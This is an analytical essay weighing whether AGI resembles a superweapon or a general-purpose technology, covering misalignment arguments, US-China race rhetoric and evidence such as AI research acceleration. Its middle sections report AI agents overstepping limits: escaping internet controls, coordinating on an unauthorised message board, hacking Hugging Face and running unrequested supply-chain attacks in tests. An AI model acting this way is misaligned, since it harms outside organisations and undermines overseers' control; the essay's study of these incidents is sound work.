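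In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled the question. More observation would not settle the chance of a nuclear war in the same way.

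They doubt the risk mainly because organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work well. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

They accept that leading models had shown some deceptive behaviour by 2025, but call deception "a mere engineering problem". They argue that developers can examine a system's internals and use AI to help detect lies. If a system misbehaves anyway, the measures that protect banks and power grids from hackers should limit the damage.

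A system good enough at deception would pass the early tests, because they measure behaviour. The outcome then depends on whether developers get better at detecting deception as fast as systems get better at deceiving. In Aschenbrenner's example of a million lines of code, developers might not keep up.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on customers being cautious. In a May report on the AI market, CNAS (2026) expects businesses and governments to be fairly careful buyers, but says consumers often know much less than the seller. When an AI company uses a model internally, there is no outside buyer. CNAS thinks this can create risks of misuse and misalignment that governments struggle to manage.

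### A danger to its own builder

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagree with both framings. They argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, including its builders.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot be sure what goals an AI will have. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's behaviour scores well instead of writing its goals directly, so the resulting system may pursue something they never chose. Almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to work against people, and it would be better at this than they would be at stopping it. Its builders would not get a second attempt to correct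 the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to work on superintelligence.

On this view, AI compares poorly to both a bomb, which does not resist being dismantled, and electricity, which does not plan. This view also holds that a race to superintelligence has no winner. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) responds to Dario Amodei, who wants democracies to stay ahead of China and also warns that AI could escape human control. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, alliances and engineers.

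The possibility that AI escapes human control is a hard problem for the superweapon framing. The more capable a system must be to defeat a nuclear power, the more harm it could do to its owner if it stopped obeying. Aschenbrenner can consistently answer that alignment is solvable, but researchers have not yet solved it, and AGI would become a decisive weapon only if they did so first.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case is strongest if AI capability jumps. If it rises gradually, early systems will misbehave while people can still switch them off, and developers can learn from the failures. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from weak systems would apply to one strong enough to overpower humanity. They may be right, but nobody can check this safely in advance. Their remedy also requires governments to know that no rival is building a superintelligence in secret, so it faces the same verification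 problem as an arms control treaty.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* treats large-scale misalignment or loss of control as a possible but not certain danger. The paper lists it fourth among five ways AGI could shift power. The others are economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political after-effects.

Loss of control could weaken a country that had won the race. If an American system damaged only American banks and power grids, China would gain without doing anything. But damage that spread through networks both countries use would hurt both, which is one reason MAIM's supporters think a state might sabotage a rival's reckless project.

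CNAS recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. That looks risky in this light, because if the Chinese system were misaligned, a stolen copy would be too.

RAND likewise treats control as part of national competition, counting the management of large-scale AI risk as one of five races between countries, alongside the races to reach AGI and to adopt AI. It also warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, in which case a country's gains would depend on how much benefit remained after subtracting the damage.

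### The attack on Hugging Face

This was mostly theoretical until July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and it describes what they did as misaligned with the tasks it had given them.

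Three investigators from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

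People had chances to notice sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes agents gaining administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. In a separate test on the same day, another model gave itself such access using something earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says it worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. In late August, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

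Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests since April, the Anadolu Agency reported.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades a loss of control by its severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and its persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop. On this scale, the Hugging Face attack ranks low on severity because it did little lasting harm to people. It ranks somewhat higher on persistence because it went on for days without OpenAI knowing.

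### What the attack does to each position

Aschenbrenner predicted that alignment failures might look like isolated incidents, such as an agent committing fraud or copying itself out of a company's computers. The attack fits that description well. He also feared that, in a fast intelligence explosion, the first notable failure might already be catastrophic. The attack was not catastrophic, so developers have at least had a warning.

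The evidence is mixed for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that agents trained to pursue a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous. Their example was a boat-racing program that went round in circles hitting the same targets for points. OpenAI's agents also seem to have focused on a score, and Hugging Face found that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed (Fortune, 2026). But enough succeeded to get the agents into another company's systems.

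The remedies, on the other hand, look like ordinary engineering. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it. OpenAI also found that the settings for the public version of ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Whether that is enough depends on the starting rate. If a model attacked infrastructure in one test out of ten, a hundredfold reduction would leave one in a thousand, which is still a lot for a product with millions of users.

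Those settings may also restrain a model without removing the cause of its misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause. An engineer would ask the same questions after a bridge collapsed, but until somebody answers them, calling misalignment an "engineering problem" describes how people hope to deal with it more than what they can already do.

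The attack supports only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Agents trying to understand a test took access nobody had given them, which shows how an ordinary aim could lead to a grab for power. But they were also rather careful. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and that it ran every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. The agents also did not end up beyond human control. Still, in the personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and suggests it might be the last one people get.

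### Does anyone wait for reliable behaviour?

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on companies holding back systems that behave badly, as OpenAI did after the attack. It paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

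That is fairly good evidence that reliability affects which models reach the public, but it does not cover the period before release, when the July attack happened. To find out how well a model can hack, a developer has to relax the restrictions that normally stop it from hacking. The early, low-stakes testing that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on can therefore itself be dangerous, and the harm from OpenAI's testing reached a company that had not bought or installed anything.

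Critics of racing predict that competition will shorten safety work. OpenAI kept testing its models after the warning signs that Axios describes, which fits this prediction, but ordinary carelessness would explain it equally well. The pauses in training count against the simplest form of the prediction, because a company convinced that a few months would decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to have stopped voluntarily.

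Still, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and what would justify starting again. In November it released another frontier model within days of releases by Anthropic and Google. METR acknowledges that a full independent investigation of an incident could take weeks or months. If openly available models are only a few months behind the frontier, a company that paused until the investigation ended could lose much of its lead.

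## Does calling AGI a superweapon provoke the race it predicts?

Governments know much less about each other's plans than companies know about their competitors' products, so they rely partly on what the other side says. Some researchers therefore worry that calling AGI a superweapon could start the race that this framing predicts.

A race provoked this way would be a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Suppose American officials say that the first country to build AGI will dominate all the others. Chinese leaders who had thought of AI as a way to improve factories might decide that they have far more to lose than they had realised, and set up a secret AGI programme. American officials would then cite the programme as proof that they had been right. But their prediction would be self-fulfilling only if the talk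 led to the programme. Chinese leaders might have started it anyway, because ChatGPT impressed them or because they could no longer buy American chips.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They thought race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, whether or not anyone was seriously racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him calling the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

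### Why racing might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They conclude that racing would be dangerous even for the likely winner, because a nuclear-armed rival would have good reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project finished. Secrecy would not solve the problem. If spies could get in, the rival could keep pace by stealing the research, and if they could not, it would have more reason to attack.

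A project that built AGI might lose control of it, because a decisive advantage requires very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to develop safeguards. Even if the project kept control, the few people in charge of a weapon that could beat every foreign army could also use it at home, which might end the American democracy the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma. Unlike the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with invented payoffs. If both countries hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when

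10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above one in nine, so very little trust is needed.

Calling AGI a superweapon could lower p, because a country that hears its rival promise to win will expect less restraint. It could also make being left behind look much worse. If a country values that outcome at −10 instead of 0, it needs to be about 58% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. A country that values racing alone at more than 10 will race whatever it expects its rival to do, which turns the trust dilemma into a Prisoner's Dilemma.

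Exaggerating a rival's ambitions has a similar effect. In another example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds its own. If the true chance of a Chinese project were 5%, waiting would have been safer.

The argument depends on governments fearing war and loss of control as much as Katzke and Futerman do. A president who thinks engineers will solve the control problem, and that China will not dare to attack, may well prefer winning alone to mutual restraint.

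### The German bomb and the missile gap

American work on the atomic bomb began partly out of fear of a German one. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. But in 1942 German officials decided against building a bomb on an industrial scale. In late 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers that showed how little the Germans had done. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but the project continued and tested a bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

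So a mistaken belief about a rival helped produce a real weapon. But American talk did not provoke the Germans, since the project was secret. The Soviet Union did respond to the project, partly because the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies supplied more direct evidence.

The missile gap of the late 1950s better fits the claim that such warnings are self-fulfilling. After Sputnik, American intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. By September 1961 the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. There was no gap, but Kennedy's government still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly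 to make up for its weakness in long-range ones. It then built long-range missiles so quickly, partly in response to the American buildup, that by the early 1970s it had more than the United States.

Even here, American talk was only part of the cause. The Americans were partly reacting to Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles, and a thousand Minutemen would have worried Moscow whatever anyone in Washington had said. But correcting the estimate did not stop the build-up, which suggests that a false alarm is hard to call off once the armed forces and their contractors have plans that depend on it.

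### Who gains from race language in Washington

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, ran a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the president that America must win the AI war. His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Transformer, an AI policy publication, collects many such cases. The *New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

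Companies have also cited the race with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though he gave other reasons. In 2025 Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

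People invoke the AI race to justify opposite policies. Anthropic invokes it to defend chip controls, and David Sacks invoked it to defend exports. Race language therefore gives little help in choosing between policies, but it makes any policy sound urgent. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that Americans mostly use the race to justify policies they have already chosen. He thinks the idea is more deeply rooted in China.

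None of this shows that the warnings are false. Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres, but he may have bet on what he already believed. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its writer produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent support. Transformer's main funder also funded some of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy.

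### Is China racing to AGI?

On this question, CNAS considers four interpretations of what is happening in China and concludes that the truth may be a messy mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

Chan told Congress more bluntly that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal. He says China is instead racing to make models cheaper to run, to get people at home and abroad to adopt them, and to put AI into robots, cars and other machines. On the Brookings podcast he called the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI matters but not that AGI should be the goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. The government also has not gathered the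 country's computing power into one programme, which a state-led push for AGI would probably require.

Other analysts think this picture understates China's interest in AGI. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but say it has "by no means de-emphasized" AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing sees AGI and wide adoption as reinforcing each other. Part of the disagreement is about language. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean only a model that can do many jobs.

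If American talk had moved Beijing towards AGI, Chinese policy should have changed soon after the most dramatic American statements.

| What happened | What Beijing did next |
|---|---|
| March 2016: Google's AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, a champion Go player | July 2017: plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| October 2022: US chip controls | A faster push to make chips at home |
| November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | April 2023: the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, calls for attention to general AI |
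| June to November 2024: Aschenbrenner's essays and the call for an American Manhattan Project | No known AGI programme |
| July 2025: the American plan to win the race | August 2025: the "AI+" plan for wide adoption |

The clearest shifts followed products and chip controls. Chinese interest in AGI has also fallen at times. Some delegates to China's annual legislative meetings were enthusiastic about an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but a year later most saw AGI as a distant goal, according to AEI's *China's AI Strategy*. The AI+ plan does not mention AGI. In March 2026, the new five-year plan included a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That promise came after the American statements, but also after DeepSeek's success and three years after the Politburo's remark.

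Singer and Sheehan (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*. They think Beijing's balance between controlling and promoting AI shifts with how its leaders see China's economy and technological position. If they are right, a much better American model would change Chinese policy more than an American speech would.

Beijing responded strongly on chips. Chan traces the urgency to the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and against sales of ASML's best machines, and then to Biden's controls. He compares China's effort to build its own chip supply chain to the Manhattan Project. According to Transformer, fear of losing a race to AGI was part of the reason for Biden's controls, though in 2022 officials mostly gave military reasons in public. If Transformer is right, the superweapon framing has already helped provoke a race in chips, but through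 the policies Washington adopted rather than through what Beijing heard Americans say about AGI.

American talk may also have weakened people in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's Action Plan came out in July 2025. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. This is only one person's remark, but it describes the effect that Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about.

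### Chinese fears about nuclear weapons

Some Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could be decisive. On 23 November 2026 Chris Buckley of the *New York Times* reported on more than 100 recent Chinese studies, and *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Buckley's findings. The researchers worry that AI could help American forces find, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, so that too few would survive to retaliate. Two of them, from the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

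La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes that Buckley's investigation does not show that AI can already find China's missiles and includes no official statement from Beijing. Researchers at Chinese military institutes may also have reasons to stress the American threat, much as American contractors stress the Chinese one. Still, fear of American AI could make China less willing to limit its arsenal of about 620 warheads. This could create a security dilemma, in which Americans take a growing Chinese arsenal as a sign of aggression.

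The studies are much weaker evidence that American language is to blame. The researchers are worried about sensors, targeting and faster decisions, which would be threatening whatever they were called. China's nuclear build-up also started well before American strategists began talking about a race to superintelligence. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and argues that its size has followed Chinese leaders' views about who their main adversary is. Carnegie Endowment (2024) found experts divided over whether the build-up was a response to American missile defences and precision weapons or came from China's own ambitions. Experts will find it harder to agree on the cause of an AGI programme, which is less visible from satellites than a nuclear build-up.

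The rhetoric also hasn't stopped the two governments from talking. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*.

### Would there be a race anyway?

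Companies would probably compete hard to build AGI even if no politician had compared it to a weapon. Chan puts the planned 2026 spending of the four biggest American cloud companies at $650 billion. These companies expect to make money from the spending, and their closest competitors are mostly each other. The Wire China calls the story that America is racing China to AGI misleading, but accepts that the leading companies take the goal of building AGI seriously.

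Armed forces also want AI that falls far short of AGI. CSET (2026) notes a *New York Times* article from April on the accelerating global race to build autonomous weapons. A drone that finds its own target is useful whether or not anyone expects superintelligence, and other armies will want one too.

Saying less would not necessarily reassure a rival, as Flyorov's letter to Stalin shows. Chinese officials can see American data centres in satellite images, and if Washington stopped talking about AGI, they might suspect it had something to hide. They can also read the advice of American experts such as those at CNAS, which doubts that AGI is Beijing's main goal but still wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might block a Chinese AGI project. A cautious Chinese planner would have to take such advice seriously.

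Calling AGI a superweapon could still affect what kind of race it is. A government might bomb a rival's data centre if it thinks the rival wants permanent domination, but has no reason to if it thinks the rival wants better software. Fear of domination would also make it less willing to accept inspections or slow down for safety.

### How to tell cause from coincidence

The dates in the table can at most suggest that American rhetoric influenced Chinese policy, because American statements, products and restrictions often come at about the same time. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model, and three days later he made "global AI dominance" official policy. Any change in Chinese policy that spring could have been a response to any of these. The autumn of 2026 has the same problem. Trump declared on 29 September that whoever wins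 superintelligence wins, but within two months the United States had also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips and three American companies had released new frontier models.

How a government responds is better evidence of its motive than when it responds. A government reacting to chip controls would build chip factories, as China has. One that had come to see AGI as a decisive weapon would be more likely to pool its computing power, move its best researchers into secret work and restrict their travel. If China did this soon after an American announcement, with no new product or chip rule to explain it, the case that the superweapon framing is self-fulfilling would be much stronger.

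The best evidence would be internal documents in which Chinese officials give each other their reasons, but most of those will stay secret for decades. Published research is a rough substitute. Someone could count how many of the studies Buckley collected cite American speeches and strategies as the reason for concern, and how many cite American satellites, chips and targeting systems.

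## What evidence would show which framing fits, and what does it show so far?

To test whether AGI would be a superweapon, we need measurements that would differ between the two framings. Some of the most widely quoted figures about AI would be much the same under both. Private papers might one day show why a government raced for AGI, but they cannot show whether AGI would be a superweapon.

### Why benchmark scores decide so little

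Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, are the clearest example. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November with a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard.

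Rising test scores would be expected under either framing, because general-purpose technologies also keep improving for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect scores to rise faster than the models' usefulness. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites GPT-4, an older OpenAI model that reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam. The exam rewards memorised knowledge, which language models are good at. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no single correct answer, so it is much harder to turn into a test.

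Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence in a superweapon world / chance of it in a general-purpose world)

Suppose someone starts at 50/50 and makes these rough guesses:

| Evidence | Chance in a superweapon world | Chance in a general-purpose world | Belief in the superweapon framing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
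| Benchmark scores keep rising fast | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| AI research speeds itself up without extra staff or chips | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| A company reports that its research is doing this | 66% | 36% | 65% |

Benchmark scores barely change belief in the superweapon framing, but self-accelerating research would change it a lot. If that acceleration never happened, belief would fall to 31%. The last row assumes that a company would report the acceleration 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not, and this chance of error removes more than half of the effect on belief.

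Three reports based on the same company's data are not three independent pieces of evidence. If together they justify raising confidence in a framing from 50% to 65%, counting them separately would raise it to 86%.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence so far comes from METR, which worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

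Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how much METR's estimate depends on its choices. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR also interviewed only about 15 people.

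Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* notes that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

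Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic and less reliable. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been under 1% in February, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

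If the staff are right, a 12-fold gain for individuals has only doubled the company's progress, so something else, such as the supply of chips for experiments, must be holding research back. Otherwise, we should discount what other developers' staff say too. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead looked at how much code Anthropic's staff were merging, which was eight times as much a day as in 2021–2024. He inferred that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

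Even people with access disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold of AI doubling the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report expressed less certainty, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

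On 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but a rival government that planned to act when an American company automated its research would struggle to know when that had happened.

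Anthropic had conflicting incentives. It was about to sell shares, so it could gain from looking fast. But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company had also promised to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring in place by the time it reached the threshold. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.

### Does a doubling lead to an intelligence explosion?

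Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate faster progress from progress that sustains its own acceleration without any growth in staff or chips. For the second, three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They put the last at about 6.5, meaning that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle number therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

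At 9%, the three numbers multiply to about 0.59, so each round of improvement would support a next round only 59% as large. Growth would slow unless companies kept adding researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the 9% has been rising. They published it in September, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, but the two results are compatible because Anthropic was still adding other inputs while its progress doubled.

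They also warn that acceleration could be a "growth spurt". Suppose AI is good at making one kind of calculation more efficient, and that calculation already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency. AI can at most double that efficiency, and then progress has to come from something else. One year of fast progress at Anthropic cannot rule this out.

An acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving very quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code, and slowly at those that matter most to the economy. Hacking is often easy to check too, since it is usually clear whether an attack got into a system. A narrow acceleration might therefore produce something close to a superweapon in cyberspace while factories and hospitals changed slowly.

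Researchers still lack basic data. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research. They want companies to publish that spending and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

How much the METR result should change someone's mind depends on what they expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The newsletter's writer had already expected something like a doubling, so he changed his views only slightly.

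### Cyber capability and restricted release

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk for cybersecurity in February 2026. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the next level, "Critical". The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, reaching them through software they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports a rate of 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

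This is the strongest current evidence that AI is like a weapon, but models that are good at hacking fit both framings. The framings differ on whether attackers or defenders gain more from such models. A simulation cannot show how quickly a real army or power company would notice an attack and recover. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Cyber do not settle the question either, because a company might restrict a model for fear of lawsuits. A better measure would be how long organisations take to repair serious flaws after AI finds them, compared with how long attackers need to exploit them, and how that comparison is changing.

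### Adoption, profit and productivity

The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace it would take almost ten years to reach 80%, though adoption often speeds up once a technology is familiar. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their profits stayed at 37%.

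AI companies' sales have grown much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that combined revenue at frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of the acceleration comes from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. That shift raises the combined growth rate even if no company grows faster than before.

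The best productivity evidence shows that gains from AI shrink between the writing of code and its use by customers. MIT Sloan reported in September that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These are impressions, and few firms would notice a small effect.

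Ding would expect slow productivity gains. Such gains count against the version of the superweapon argument in which one country outgrows the rest of the world, but hardly at all against the possibility of a decisive cyberattack, which could come while most firms were still running pilot projects. A sudden jump in productivity across many industries would be much more informative, because it would count heavily against the view that diffusion takes decades.

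### Who controls the laboratories?

If AGI were about to become a superweapon, we would expect governments to take over the companies building it, or at least station officials inside them. Instead, Anthropic sold shares to the public, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company had disclosed its research threshold in a document for investors.

On 30 November Dario Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. He also announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and asked Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the delay happened, because only the company knew the original start date.

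This is moderately good evidence that Washington does not yet believe AGI is a superweapon. It is weaker evidence about the technology itself, since officials might be slow to see what is coming. The indicator would also change if a government took over the laboratories because it wrongly believed AGI was decisive.

### The indicators side by side

| Indicator | A superweapon world predicts | A general-purpose world predicts | Latest reading | How well it separates them |
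|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Fast progress | Fast progress | Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index (November 2026) | Hardly at all |
| Automation of AI research | Acceleration that sustains itself and widens the leader's lead | Steady help from AI, with people and chips as limits | About 2× at Anthropic, according to METR (October 2026); 9% against a 15% threshold, according to Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) | Well, if outsiders can check it |
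| Cyber capability | Attacks that a major power cannot recover from | Better attacks, then better defence | Astra at "Critical"; 29.2% in UK tests (September 2026) | Poorly for test scores, well for recovery times |
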